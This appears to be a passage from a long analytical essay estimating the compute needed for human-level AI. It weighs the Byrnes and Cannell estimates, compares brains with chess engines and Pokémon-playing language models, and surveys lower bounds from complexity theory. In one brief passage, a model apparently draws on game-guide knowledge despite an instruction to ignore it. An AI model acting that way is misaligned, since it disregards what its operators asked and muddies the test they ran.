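Cannell and Byrnes roughly agree on one GPU per mind, but they disagree on whether anyone could run a single mind by itself. Cannell's objection makes little difference to the cost per mind for a company that wants thousands of artificial workers. If the objection is right, though, somebody with a gaming PC could not run even one, and Byrnes's conclusions about regulation depend on whether they could.

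Byrnes replies that Cannell's figures are for a network wired like the brain, whereas he is asking about the same algorithm in whatever form suits the chip. If the brain represents each idea by a random group of active neurons, a program could instead give each idea a serial number and look it up, without simulating any neurons. The cortex also contains small columns of about 100 closely connected neurons, and a programmer might replace each column with a single function.

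The engineer who counted multiplications made a similar estimate of 68 TB of memory, which would require 960 data-centre GPUs costing about $24 million. Byrnes pointed out that existing models recognise images, synthesise speech and control robots with 100 to 100,000 times less memory. The engineer conceded that a system probably would not need exactly 68 TB, but maintained that a machine needs a separate copy of an algorithm for every input it processes in parallel. Main memory does not generally have to hold these copies. For example, a GPU running an image network can store a filter once and apply it to every part of the picture.

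*The Dimensionality Gap* (2026) extends the objection to all conventional chips, arguing that their structure does not match the brain's three-dimensional web of connections. Such a mismatch increases the compute needed to reproduce the web, which is quantity (b). It increases (c) only if the brain's algorithm itself needs that kind of web, and nobody can tell whether it does without knowing the algorithm.

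### Whether compact knowledge is slower to use

Cannell also argues that even if Byrnes is right about the 10 GB, compressing the brain's knowledge to fit on one card could raise the compute needed well above 10^14 FLOP/s. Programs often save computation by using more memory. For example, a small neural network can store a three-dimensional scene compactly, but it has to use all of its numbers to work out the colour of a single point. A large lookup table of the same scene takes far more space but finds the point in a few steps, and the brain may be more like the table.

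If so, Byrnes replies, the brain should need far less arithmetic than a compact language model for the same amount of thinking. By his count, GPT-3 takes 3 × 10^11 FLOP to process a word or part of a word and learn from it. Suppose this corresponds to a thought lasting 0.3 seconds in the tenth of the cortex that handles similar material. At 10^14 FLOP/s for the whole cortex, that tenth would use 3 × 10^12 FLOP, ten times as much as GPT-3. Cannell counts about 8 × 10^11 FLOP for GPT-3 and between 3 × 10^11 and 3 × 10^12 for the brain, so he considers them roughly equal, and he adds that the brain learned language from perhaps a hundredth of the data.

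The comparison is too loose to settle the question, because nobody knows whether one step of GPT-3 accomplishes as much as 0.3 seconds of human thought. Changing that assumption could shift the result by a factor of ten in either direction. Still, the comparison counts against the idea that the brain saves several orders of magnitude of arithmetic by spreading its knowledge over so many synapses.

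In his 2024 corrections, Byrnes also admitted that he had been careless about the difference between how much information a system has stored and how much it can store. A model with 100 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) that has been trained on a single word can store a lot of information but has stored almost none. He now thinks that spare capacity is important for learning, because a learner may have to keep track of a huge number of unlikely hypotheses in case evidence for one of them builds up. This gives him a specific reason to worry that memory bandwidth is a serious constraint after all. He kept his probabilities because he believes that a running system rarely needs to update those hypotheses and can usually work from a much smaller store of beliefs.

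### A missing principle, and who gets there first

Byrnes lists ways he might be wrong by a factor of 1,000 or more. The one he finds most likely is that researchers fail to discover some principle that makes the brain efficient, reach human level anyway by using enormous amounts of compute, and still haven't found the principle a few years later. In that case his estimate of (c) could be correct while (e) stayed thousands of times higher. Next he lists unknown unknowns, and then the possibility that his argument about memory is confused and an AGI needs 10 to 100 TB. He thinks people are unlikely to keep using a needlessly complicated algorithm, because he expects somebody to work out which part of it is needed within three years.

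Byrnes has since become more definite about how AGI will arrive. In his June 2025 essay *Foom & Doom 1*, he says he expects that large language models will never reach AGI, and he thinks a different method, closer to the cortex's learning algorithm, will get there. His claim about one gaming GPU now covers training such a system from scratch as well as running it. He expects the training to take at least 1,000 times less compute than it did for the language models of 2022, and refers back to the 2023 essay for the reasoning.

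GPT-4, his example of a model from 2022, took 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train, so a thousandth of that is 2 × 10^22. At 8.3 × 10^13 FLOP/s, a single RTX 4090 would need more than seven years. Byrnes says that training on one consumer GPU might take many months. That is consistent with these figures if the card runs at 10^15 FLOP/s, Cannell's upper limit for it on dense tables of numbers, or if training takes much less than 2 × 10^22 FLOP. The objection about sparse activity is therefore more serious for training the system than for running it. In practice, Byrnes expects researchers to use about ten data-centre GPUs and finish in a couple of weeks.

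The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt replied that he expects someone with a much bigger cluster to automate large parts of AI research more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming GPU. Early versions of a new method are usually inefficient, and he sees no reason why a brain-like method would be an exception. To match top experts, the first version might need 1,000 times as much compute as a human brain uses in a lifetime, and improving it could take considerable time.

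Greenblatt's objection is compatible with Byrnes's figure for a mature system, but it matters for forecasting what the first systems will need. Byrnes argued in 2023 that the first one might not appear on a giant cluster, because people do far more experimenting on small ones and a startup or university group could find the new method. In 2025 he added that getting from the first impressive results to superintelligence might take only 0 to 30 person-years of work, which would leave little time for an inefficient stage. A note from July 2026 responds to the counterexample of language models, which have become more efficient through a long series of improvements. Byrnes attributes those improvements largely to the models' dependence on huge amounts of data and compute, and does not expect a brain-like method to need a similar series.

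## Chess and Pokémon: comparing a brain and a program on one task

Byrnes's estimate is for a program that nobody has written. For some tasks the program already exists, so we can count its operations and compare them with a person's.

A chip multiplies 47 by 86 in one FLOP. A person might need ten seconds to do it mentally, during which 10^15 spikes pass through the brain's synapses, at a rate of 10^14 per second. In *Power and Presence*, Moravec (1998) rates computers in millions of instructions per second (MIPS). He puts people's general ability to calculate below a millionth of a MIPS, which is less than one instruction a second, and the whole brain at 100 million MIPS. These figures differ by a factor of 10^14 but are compatible, because the first measures how fast a person can calculate and the second estimates how fast a computer must be to do everything the brain does.

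Brains are bad at multiplication, so nobody concludes from their slowness at it that a brain is equivalent to a machine doing less than one operation a second. Chess seemed different because playing it well appeared to take all of a clever person's intelligence.

### From Deep Blue to a home computer

In 1997 IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov. It had 30 ordinary processors and 480 chips made for chess, and it examined about 200 million positions a second. Moravec estimated that those chips did the work of a 3-million-MIPS computer, about 1/30 of his figure for the brain, which he had scaled up from the retina. He thought it plausible that Kasparov, "but hardly anyone else", could apply his brain to chess with an efficiency of 1/30, and he took the result as support for his brain estimate.

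The support is weak, because the fraction depends on how good Deep Blue's program was. *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020) reports an experiment in which Stockfish 8, a chess program from 2016, played thousands of games against slowed-down copies of itself and against older programs. Chess players measure strength in Elo points, and a 200-point lead means winning about three-quarters of the available score. Stockfish 8 reached Kasparov's level of 2850 at about 68 MIPS, which a desktop PC of 1994 could provide. By Moravec's method, Kasparov's efficiency would then be one part in 1.5 million, even though his brain was the same and only the software had changed. The match also could not have shown that the brain estimate was right to within a factor of ten, because a brain of a billion MIPS would have implied an efficiency of 1/300, which is no less plausible for a game that nobody evolved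 to play.

The follow-up, *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, counts positions instead of relying on MIPS ratings, and moves the date of the PC to 1997. Stockfish 8 played at a rating of about 2800 when it examined 68,000 positions per move. At three minutes a move, Deep Blue would have examined 36 billion, half a million times as many. Stockfish does more work on each position than Deep Blue did, so the reduction in computation is smaller, about 44,000-fold by the MIPS figures. In a separate test, *Stockfish and Lc0, test at different number of nodes*, Stockfish 13 needed fewer than 100,000 positions per move to match a top human. Its opponent's rating came from a scale calibrated on games against people.

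Later versions need even fewer. In *The future of computer chess*, posted on a chess programmers' forum, Zhukov (2025) relayed an estimate that Stockfish 17.1 becomes superhuman at around 100 positions a second. An Intel 386, a processor from the 1980s, might manage 350, but a computer of that period would probably lack the memory for the program's neural network. Another contributor argued that, for this reason, much of the apparent progress in chess software is really progress in memory. But small programs can also be very strong. One called ice4 fits in 4,096 bytes and is rated 3151 on a list of computer players.

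The forum thread also gives a rating of 1950 for the Mephisto Nigel Short, a chess computer sold in the 1990s. That is the level of a strong club player, and most people who know the rules would lose to the machine. It used a 5 MHz 6502, the processor whose transistors Jonas and Kording studied, and carried out roughly one or two million 8-bit instructions a second.

Comparing these programs with a brain requires counting operations of any kind, not only floating-point operations (FLOP). Stockfish, for example, does most of its computation in low-precision fixed-point arithmetic, according to SPEC's *706.stockfish_r*, the description of a processor speed test. A count of floating-point operations would leave out most of that computation.

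We can estimate the FLOP needed for a chess move from a network that does not look ahead. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) studies BT4, a Leela Chess Zero network that plays at grandmaster level by passing the position through the network once. A Leela network of this type has 191 million parameters, according to *Chessformer* (2026). If it uses each parameter for one multiplication and one addition on each of the 64 squares, a move takes about 2.4 × 10^10 FLOP. A brain running at 10^15 FLOP/s for three minutes would use 1.8 × 10^17 FLOP, about seven million times as much. At three seconds a move, the ratio is still over 100,000.

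A program can reach the same strength with different mixtures of knowledge and search. In *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026), one network plays at 1,658 Elo without looking ahead and at 3,251 with 100,000 searches per move, which take under five seconds on a consumer graphics card. Compute used in training or research can therefore replace compute used during the game. The Stockfish project uses thousands of processor cores to test over 10,000 possible improvements a year. A 1997 PC could have beaten Kasparov with a program that nobody at the time knew how to write.

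### Insects and crows

Christiano said in a 2018 80,000 Hours interview (*Paul Christiano on how OpenAI is developing real solutions*) that playing chess much better than a human takes a brain "very much smaller than an insect brain".

Byrnes checked the remark by comparing a superhuman chess network with fewer than 50 million parameters to a honeybee with perhaps a billion synapses. This compares how much the two can store. Their rates of computation can also be compared. If a bee's synapses each receive 0.1 to 1 spikes a second, as Carlsmith assumes for people, the bee has 10^8 to 10^9 spikes through synapses each second. Stockfish 8 at Kasparov's level needs about 7 × 10^7 instructions a second, and a Leela network that makes one move every three minutes averages 1.4 × 10^8 FLOP/s. Chess at this level therefore needs about as much computation as a bee's brain, or somewhat less. "Very much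 smaller" is fair if the estimate for Stockfish 17.1 is right, or if bees' neurons fire much more often than people's.

Christiano thinks that science makes better use of a human brain than chess does, but that nobody knows how much better. He finds it quite conceivable that a system as smart as a crow, but designed for science and engineering, would beat humans "pretty badly" at those tasks.

Chess makes this easier to believe because it shows that a task can feel as if it needs all of a person's intelligence and still need very little computation, though science may not be such a task. Chess programmers also had advantages that someone designing a scientific crow would lack: the rules are known exactly, a program can play millions of games against itself, and every game ends with an undisputed result.

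### The Pokémon calculation

Chess engines can only play chess. In 2026, general-purpose language models finished two Pokémon games, which children usually play. In these games, the player explores towns and caves, trains creatures to fight, wins badges from eight gym leaders and finally beats a group of champions.

In May, Claude Opus 4.7, a model from the AI company Anthropic, finished *Pokémon Red* on a public stream. *A year late, Claude finally beats Pokemon* describes the run. The model played through a harness, software that sent it pictures of the game, passed on its button presses and highlighted the squares it could walk on. Two earlier versions had got stuck near the end of the game, in a cave where the player must push boulders onto switches, largely because they could not see or recognise the switches. In June, Anthropic reported that a newer model, Claude Fable 5, had finished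 the remake, *Pokémon FireRed*, using only raw screenshots, with no maps or navigation aids.

In a 2026 post on the blog Planned Obsolescence, the forecaster Ajeya Cotra compares Fable with a ten-year-old. She says Fable played for about 50 hours, close to what she thinks a typical ten-year-old would need. She thinks the fairest comparison is how much compute each uses to reach the same performance. She estimates that the child's brain uses about 10^15 FLOP/s and a frontier model perhaps 4 × 10^11 FLOP per token. From these figures, she concludes that Claude is "significantly more efficient" at learning the game. Neither she nor Anthropic says how many tokens it used.

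At 10^15 FLOP/s, the child's brain uses 1.8 × 10^20 FLOP in 50 hours (180,000 seconds). The model would have to process 450 million tokens to use as much.

A partial repeat of the experiment gives a rough token count. In *I replicated the vision-only Pokémon run Anthropic showcased*, the blogger qingze describes building a similar harness and letting Fable 5 play for 2,000 turns, each consisting of one screenshot and one decision. The model won the first badge and got through about a tenth of the story. A typical turn added about 1,070 tokens of new input and 260 tokens of output. At that pace, the whole game would take 20,000 turns and 27 million tokens, or 1.1 × 10^19 FLOP, which is a seventeenth of what the child uses.

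The table changes one assumption at a time:

| Assumption | Child, FLOP | Program, FLOP | Child divided by program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 1.8 × 10^20 | 1.1 × 10^19 | 17 |
| The child needs 25 hours | 9 × 10^19 | 1.1 × 10^19 | 8 |
| The brain runs at 10^13 FLOP/s | 1.8 × 10^18 | 1.1 × 10^19 | 0.17 |
| The brain runs at 10^17 FLOP/s | 1.8 × 10^22 | 1.1 × 10^19 | 1,700 |
| Only a tenth of the brain counts | 1.8 × 10^19 | 1.1 × 10^19 | 1.7 |
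| The model uses ten times as much per token | 1.8 × 10^20 | 1.1 × 10^20 | 1.7 |
| The game takes 160,000 turns | 1.8 × 10^20 | 8.5 × 10^19 | 2 |
| Tokens read again each turn count in full | 1.8 × 10^20 | 1.6 × 10^20 | 1.1 |
| The model processes 1.88 billion tokens | 1.8 × 10^20 | 7.5 × 10^20 | 0.24 |

The speeds of 10^13 and 10^17 FLOP/s are the ends of Carlsmith's range. Switching from one to the other changes the answer by a factor of 10,000, which is enough by itself to change whether the brain or the program comes out ahead.

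The figure of 160,000 turns comes from the game's clock, which advanced only 19 minutes over the 2,000 turns, while qingze puts a human playthrough at about 25 hours. Progress through the story is probably a better basis for estimating total turns, but later parts of the game are harder than the first tenth.

On each turn the model also reused about 18,700 tokens from earlier turns. The computer had stored the results of processing them, so reusing them took much less arithmetic than processing them again. These tokens put more load on memory than on arithmetic, and the starting case excludes them.

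The last row uses a total from a different run, with a different game and model. *Google AI Agent Achieves Pokémon Victory with “Operation Zombie Phoenix”*, published by Quantum Zeitgeist, reports that Google's Gemini 3 Pro finished *Pokémon Crystal* in 17 days using 1.88 billion tokens. That total may include tokens that the model read more than once, but it is still a reason not to rely on a count extrapolated from 2,000 turns.

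### What the model already knew

Cotra's claim is about learning, but Fable did not learn the game only by playing it. In qingze's run, it wrote the name of an item, Oak's Parcel, in its notes 141 turns before the game mentioned it. Fable had evidently been trained on guides to the game, and it used what it had learned from them despite an instruction to ignore such knowledge.

To find out how much the guides had helped, qingze gave the same model and harness a fan-made Pokémon game from January 2026 that was essentially absent from the training data. In 2,000 turns of qingze's *The Brave Wanderer*, the model progressed as far as a person would in 40 to 60 minutes, compared with two and a half to three hours in *FireRed*. It also wrote 80% more tokens. For each hour of human progress, a child's brain at 10^15 FLOP/s uses about nine times as much compute as the model used in *FireRed*, but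 only two or three times as much as it used in the unfamiliar game. Some of the difference may be due to that game's harder opening maze.

Earlier learning also took compute. Ten years of life at 10^15 FLOP/s comes to 3 × 10^23 FLOP, while GPT-4 took 2 × 10^25 to train. With these totals included, the child would have used far less compute than GPT-4, and probably less than newer models too. But training serves every task the model does and every copy of it, and the child's upbringing also serves more than Pokémon, so it would be odd to count all of either toward one game.

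The result also depends on the standard of play. *SpeedrunBench* (2026) measures how many frames of *Pokémon Blue* a player needs to reach the first badge. The best model, Claude Opus 5, took 160,021, about four times the human record of 40,435. A model that finishes the game, as many children do, can still be much slower than an expert.

### Inferring the rest from one task

Even an exact ratio for Pokémon would be hard to apply to other tasks. A child playing it also sits upright, listens to the room and thinks about other things, and nobody knows what share of the 10^15 FLOP/s goes to the game. The compute a program needs to play Pokémon therefore doesn't tell us how much a machine would need to match the whole brain.

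The ratio also mixes two unknowns, the share of the brain that works on the task and how efficiently that share does it. Kasparov's one part in 1.5 million could mean that he used most of his brain very inefficiently or a small part of it more efficiently. Carlsmith's "functional method" is meant to avoid this problem. He takes a part of the brain whose job a program can already do, such as the retina, and scales the program's compute up to the size of the whole brain. Nobody can say which part to measure for chess or Pokémon. Carlsmith gives the method less weight than counts of spikes and synapses, partly because researchers are unsure what some of the parts it starts from do and how similar they are to the rest of the brain.

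Evolution did not shape brains for board games, so they are probably at their least efficient when playing chess. It refined vision and movement over hundreds of millions of years, and a program that matched people at those might save far less compute. Evolution did not select for writing software or inventing machines either, so these tasks, which forecasters care about, may be closer to chess than to vision. Byrnes nevertheless doubts that a design different from the brain's would save much. When people propose one, he usually thinks that the brain already works that way or has a better method.

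The comparison is also limited to tasks that programs can already do. Cotra says in Planned Obsolescence that she chose her 2026 milestones partly because they were easy to specify, which also made them disproportionately easy for AI. Her list included organising a wedding for 100 guests, and in August she judged that AI systems were very clearly far from doing that. No program did this task, so there was no ratio to calculate. A collection of such ratios therefore overrepresents tasks that suit machines.

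A general system has to do tasks that need a lot of compute as well as those that need little. Moravec guesses that a general-purpose machine may use ten times the resources of one specialised for a task, and for language models that play chess the ratio is much higher. At Cotra's figure of 4 × 10^11 FLOP per token, a language model uses about 17 times as much arithmetic to produce one token as a Leela network uses to choose a grandmaster-level move. Yet *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) reports that, as of April 2026, no language model was known to have reached competition level by reasoning about chess in words.

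A general system could avoid some of this compute by handing its chess games to Stockfish. But it still needs enough compute for its most demanding task, as Christiano pointed out, so cutting the compute for chess by a factor of a million doesn't reduce the total it needs unless chess was that task. A program that beats people at an easier task doesn't show whether any task needs a brain's full resources.

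## The Fourier transform and the search for a minimum

Stockfish and the Leela networks show how much computation is enough for chess, but not how much is necessary. A lower bound on the minimum (d) must hold for every possible program, so proving one requires an exact definition of the task. Human-level performance has no such definition, but the Fourier transform does, and mathematicians have looked for the minimum computation it needs for sixty years.

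The Fourier transform takes a list of n measurements, such as the air pressure at a microphone at n successive moments, and calculates how strongly each of n frequencies is present. It can be used to identify the notes in a recorded chord. The result for each frequency is a weighted sum of all n measurements, which takes about n multiplications, so calculating all n results directly takes about n² operations.

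In 1965, James Cooley and John Tukey published the fast Fourier transform (FFT), which needs far fewer operations. It adds up the even-numbered and the odd-numbered measurements separately. Each pair of half-sums gives the results for two frequencies, one by addition and the other by subtraction. This replaces one transform of n measurements with two transforms of n/2, plus about n operations to combine them. It splits the halves in the same way, then the quarters. A list of n measurements can be halved log₂ n times, so the total is about n log₂ n operations.

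For a million measurements, log n is about 20. The direct method takes 10^12 operations and the FFT takes 2 × 10^7, so anyone who had taken the direct method's count as the requirement would have overestimated it by a factor of 50,000. On a machine that does a billion operations a second, the direct method takes about 17 minutes and the FFT takes a fiftieth of a second.

### Below n log n

For decades, the minimum number of operations needed to compute the Fourier transform of n values seemed to be on the order of n log n. In 1973 Jacques Morgenstern proved that it was, but only for calculations in which no constant is larger than one, and nobody could remove that restriction.

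On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released an AI-written proof that the transform needs slightly fewer operations, about n (log n)^(1−ε). *Faster Fourier Transform* (Cook, 2026) gives ε as 10^−13. For a million measurements, this would save about six millionths of one operation. In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) does not expect anyone to use the algorithm in practice soon.

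The same release contained a method for multiplying two n-digit numbers in slightly fewer than n log n steps. David Harvey and Joris van der Hoeven had found the previous best method, at n log n, in 2019, when CNRS's *A faster method for multiplying very big numbers* described the remaining problem as proving that nothing quicker exists. In *On the recently proposed o(n log n) integer multiplication algorithm*, Harvey (2026) says n log n was widely believed to be optimal, whereas most of the other surprising results in the release "were at least supposed to be true". The new method saves a factor of (log n)^ε, and Harvey considers the gain enormous even though ε is only 2^−182. The improvements since 1971 had all saved less than a factor of log log n, which for large enough n is smaller than any fixed power of log n.

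On 24 November OpenAI settled how many operations the Fourier transform needs in the standard theoretical model, called a linear circuit. The minimum is about n√(log n), apart from factors that grow more slowly than any power of log n. Maier (2026) explains the model in *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims*. Each operation takes two values that are already available, multiplies each by any constant, and adds the results.

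The faster method processes many signals together. A polynomial predicts almost all of the results, and the few places where it fails are known in advance and can be corrected. The proof that no method takes fewer steps works by contradiction. If a circuit used too few steps, the transform's table of weights could be split into two simple tables, one very repetitive and one mostly zeros, but the table can't be split that way.

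For a million measurements, √(log n) is about 4.5, so the count falls from 20 million to 4.5 million. That is the largest possible saving at this size, and the real saving may be nothing, because "about n√(log n)" means n√(log n) times a fixed constant, which could be 2 or 10^50. The programmer Vitalik Buterin (2026), in *What AI math is like*, says that most of the algorithms AI has recently discovered appear to be "galactic", with constants so large that the algorithms don't matter at any practical size. Harvey and van der Hoeven's own method is an example. According to *integer multiplication in nlogn time* (2019), their estimates apply only to numbers with at least 2^(1729^12) binary digits, and 1729^12 is itself a 39-digit number. The linear-circuit model also ignores data movement, which Maier says dominates the running time of real FFT programs.

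Experts guessed wrong in the other direction about multiplying matrices, which are square tables of numbers. The school method for two n × n matrices takes about n³ operations. Computational Complexity's *When is it plausible that a result is optimal?* (2026), by Bill Gasarch, lists improvements to n^2.81 in 1969, n^2.376 in 1990, and n^2.3712 by August 2026. In October OpenAI reached n^2.25. Many researchers expected the exponent to fall eventually to 2, so that multiplying matrices would take only slightly more operations than writing them down. Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, describes the November result that 2.25 is the minimum, which ended this hope. Gasarch had thought that 2.25 might be the final answer, but he writes in Computational Complexity's *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026) that it never occurred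 to him that anyone would prove it.

Specialists overestimated the minimum computation needed to multiply integers and underestimated it for matrices, although both tasks can be defined in one line and had been studied for more than fifty years. Intuitions about the minimum computation needed to do a person's work deserve less trust than theirs.

### Why minimums are hard to prove

Sorting is one of the few tasks for which it is easy to prove a minimum number of steps. A million names can be arranged in 1,000,000! orders (the product of all the whole numbers up to a million). A comparison of two names has two possible results, so k comparisons can distinguish at most 2^k orders. Any method that only compares names therefore needs at least 18.5 million comparisons in the worst case, and common methods use about 20 million. The proof doesn't cover methods that use the letters directly, such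 as dealing the names into 26 piles.

Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, used a similar count in 1949 to show that most tasks are extremely hard. There are 2^100 possible inputs of 100 bits, so there are 2^(2^100) rules that give a yes or no answer to each input. Each gate in a circuit turns two bits into one in one of 16 ways, and each of those two bits comes from the input or from another gate. This gives fewer than 2^(2 × 10^29) circuits with 10^27 gates. Since 2^100 is about 1.3 × 10^30, almost all of the rules have no circuit that small. A machine that evaluated 10^15 gates a second would need more than 30,000 years to apply a typical rule to one 100-bit input.

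Shannon's argument gives no example of these hard rules. A rule picked at random is almost certainly hard, but nobody could write it down without listing its 2^100 answers. The tasks people care about have shorter descriptions, and they may all be exceptions. Lance Fortnow, who runs the same blog as Gasarch, wrote in Computational Complexity's *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (2016) that researchers lacked the tools to prove strong lower bounds and relied instead on unproved assumptions of difficulty. In Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), Gasarch writes that people usually believe such an assumption because many have looked for a faster method and failed. He adds that this is not mathematical evidence.

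The known lower bounds on the number of yes-or-no gates an ordinary circuit needs for particular tasks are still tiny. One such task is checking whether a list contains any repeats. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem*, reports that every earlier bound for problems of this kind was only a fixed multiple of the length of the input. OpenAI's November paper on matrices implies a bound of n (log n)^η gates for a list of n bits, where η is some number above zero. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (2026) confirms that this bound holds for ordinary circuits and notes that the proof gives no value for η. After half a century of work, the number of gates proven necessary to find a repeat is only slightly more than the number needed to read the list.

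Researchers can prove larger bounds if the circuit may only add and multiply numbers. On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each proved one for a function called the permanent. Suppose a table records which of n workers can do which of n jobs, with a 1 for yes and a 0 for no. The permanent is the number of ways to give every worker a different job. Computing it from the definition means choosing one entry from each row so that no two share a column, multiplying them, and adding up the products for all possible choices. The determinant, a standard quantity in algebra, uses the same products but subtracts half of them. Many terms then cancel, so about n³ operations are enough. The best known method for the permanent takes about 2^n. For 100 workers, that means about a million operations for the determinant and 10^30 for the permanent.

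The theorem, written VP ≠ VNP, is that no circuit of additions and multiplications can compute the permanent of an n-by-n table in a number of steps that grows only as a fixed power of n. Anthropic's lower bound is 2^(c (log n)^(4/3)) steps for some constant c. Aaronson (2026) points out in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* that this is far below what the best known method needs. If c were 1, a table with 1,000 rows, and so a million entries, would need at least three million operations. The known method would take about 10^301.

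### From exact functions to human work

Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) explains why the bound does not extend even to ordinary computers. Circuits that can only add and multiply may be much weaker than circuits of yes-or-no gates, which can inspect the individual digits of a number. The Fourier bound is similarly limited because it covers only methods built from weighted sums.

A minimum is even harder to prove for a task such as "do science as well as a person". A lower bound applies to a function, which has one right output for each input, but a scientific paper can have many acceptable reviews. To prove a minimum for reviewing, one would have to define "acceptable" and then show that no program using less compute could write such a review.

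Tolerance for error can also make a hard task easy. Nobody has a fast method for finding the shortest route through a long list of cities. But in 1976 Christofides and Serdyukov independently found a fast method for a route at most 50% longer than the shortest, provided that a detour is never shorter than going direct. But the Unique Games Conjecture implies that for many problems, even a slightly better approximation than the known ones is as hard to find as an exact answer. OpenAI's October release includes a proof of the conjecture. Finding out how much tolerance saves would require studying each human task separately, and most are too vague for that.

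Theorems of this kind also describe how the number of operations grows as n increases without limit, whereas people work on problems of limited size. VP ≠ VNP doesn't determine how many operations a table with 20 rows takes. People can't compute the permanent of a table with 100 rows, so a machine that matches them doesn't have to. The same limits would apply to a proof that P ≠ NP, the claim that some problems whose solutions are easy to check can't be solved quickly, so it wouldn't determine how much compute a human-level system needs. In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Fortnow advises readers not to expect AI to settle whether P ≠ NP soon.

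### Floors that can be argued

A few weak lower bounds don't depend on any deep theorem. If the right answer can depend on every part of the input, a program has to read all of it. A high-definition video feed has about two million pixels per frame and 30 frames a second, or 62 million pixels a second. A program whose output may depend on any of them needs tens of millions of operations a second, unless it reads several pixels at a time. That is about 16 million times less than Carlsmith's 10^15. Many visual tasks don't need every pixel, because most of the picture is the same as in the previous frame and people see only the centre of their view sharply. Reading text sets almost no lower bound, because a person reading 250 words a minute takes in about 25 characters a second.

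Memory also has a minimum. Suppose a task requires correct answers to N yes-or-no questions, none of which can be worked out from the others. There are 2^N possible sets of answers, and a program of fewer than N bits can't distinguish them all. If one answer in ten may be wrong, the minimum falls to about 0.53N bits. Skills may take far less memory than facts. The chess program ice4, for example, fits in 4,096 bytes.

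N is hard to estimate for a human-level system. Byrnes's figure of 10 GB, which he later raised to 100 GB, is an upper limit on what an adult has stored, and much of that is irrelevant to any particular job. A minimum for memory also doesn't imply a minimum for operations, because a program can fetch a stored fact in a few steps.

Programs can use more memory to do less computation. Chess endgame tables, for example, give the result of every position with seven or fewer pieces. A program with these tables plays such endings perfectly with almost no calculation, but the tables take up nearly 20 terabytes. In the extreme case, a program could look up the answer to every possible input in a giant table, so no argument about operations alone can rule out a very slow processor.

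A limit on memory rules out the giant table. One page of text, at 2,000 characters of eight bits each, has 2^16,000 possible contents, while the observable universe has about 10^80 atoms. With 100 GB, a program could store one-bit answers for inputs of at most 39 bits, which is just under five characters. It would have to compute everything else, and nobody has proved how much computing that takes. The minimum energy for erasing a bit limits what a brain can do, but it doesn't set a minimum for the computing a task requires.

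### Human-level intelligence on a 286

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of AI since the early 2000s, has claimed that a superintelligence could run human-level intelligence on a 286. Intel released this PC processor in 1982, and it could carry out up to about three million instructions a second and address 16 MB of memory. The claim is about (d) because it allows for a programmer far better than any human, so it doesn't count against the claim that people have failed to write such a program.

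Given enough memory, a 286 could eventually run any program, but if the program needed Carlsmith's figure of 10^15 operations for each second of human thought, an hour's thinking would take about 38,000 years. For the 286 to keep up with a person, the minimum would have to be over 300 million times lower than that figure. Stockfish 8 matches Kasparov with about 15 million times fewer operations a second than Carlsmith's figure. Even the most demanding thing people do would therefore have to need about 20 times fewer operations a second than Stockfish 8 uses to match Kasparov.

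The processor can't do tasks that depend on every pixel of a high-definition video, because the pixels arrive 20 times faster than it can execute instructions. This limit on reading input doesn't rule out reviewing papers or writing code, where the input is text.

Memory is a more serious difficulty. Byrnes's estimate for the books that Kim Peek memorised comes to about a third of a megabyte per book, well compressed. At that rate, the 286's 16 MB would hold the text of 48 books, with no room for a program. A working scientist's vocabulary, facts about the world, methods and half-remembered results probably add up to more than that. If the job needs even 20 MB of knowledge that can't be derived from the rest, a 286 without a disk can't do it, however good the program is. A large disk would remove this objection, though a processor of that period would take hours to read through 10 GB.

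So the claim is probably false for a 286 with only its own memory. If the machine has a large disk, nobody can refute the claim for text-based tasks, but this is weak support for it. Proofs are so hard to find that we would expect to lack one whether the minimum was a million operations a second or 10^14.

### Whether the brain is near-optimal at anything

If Christiano is right that the brain does at least one demanding task almost optimally, the minimum for the full list of human tasks is within a factor of ten or a hundred of (c). The 286 claim would then be false by a wide margin, unless (c) is far below Carlsmith's estimate.

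The recent results partly support one part of his reasoning, that good algorithms are common. His example of sorting is right, at least for methods based on comparisons. For a million measurements, the FFT's operation count is within a factor of five of the minimum, ignoring constant factors. For matrices with 1,000 rows, even the school method of multiplication takes only about 180 times as many operations as a method that needed n^2.25 would.

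His other example, testing whether a logical formula can be true, has held up less well. When Christiano spoke to Carlsmith, most computer scientists accepted the Exponential Time Hypothesis. It holds that for formulas with n variables, made of clauses with three variables each, every method takes at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case, for some fixed c above zero. *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics* (Moon, 2026) reports that OpenAI's models proved the hypothesis false. The number of steps can grow more slowly than 2^(cn) for any c above zero. Aaronson lowered his probability that P ≠ NP from 97% to 95% in response, then raised it to 96% after the VP ≠ VNP result. If the new method is galactic, like most of the others, older methods may still be close to the best for formulas of practical size. But in theory it greatly improves on trying every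 combination, which was a standard example of a crude method that nobody could greatly improve on.

The FFT's history also shows how an inefficient method can survive. People used the direct method, which took 50,000 times as much computation, until somebody noticed that the half-sums could be shared. Evolution may have missed similar shortcuts, particularly ones that need exact arithmetic or data stored in a convenient order.

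The other part of the argument needs an actual task, and vision looks like a good candidate because evolution had so long to refine it. The visual cortex makes up 18% of the neocortex, so if the whole brain performs 10^15 FLOP/s, the visual cortex would account for at most about 2 × 10^14 FLOP/s. The image classifier ResNet-152 takes 10^10 FLOP per picture, or 10^11 FLOP/s at ten pictures a second, which is 2,000 times less. But ResNet-152 only names what is in a picture, while the visual cortex also helps people judge distances, follow movement and guide their hands. The 2,000-fold gap could come from this difference in tasks, inefficiency in the brain, or both.

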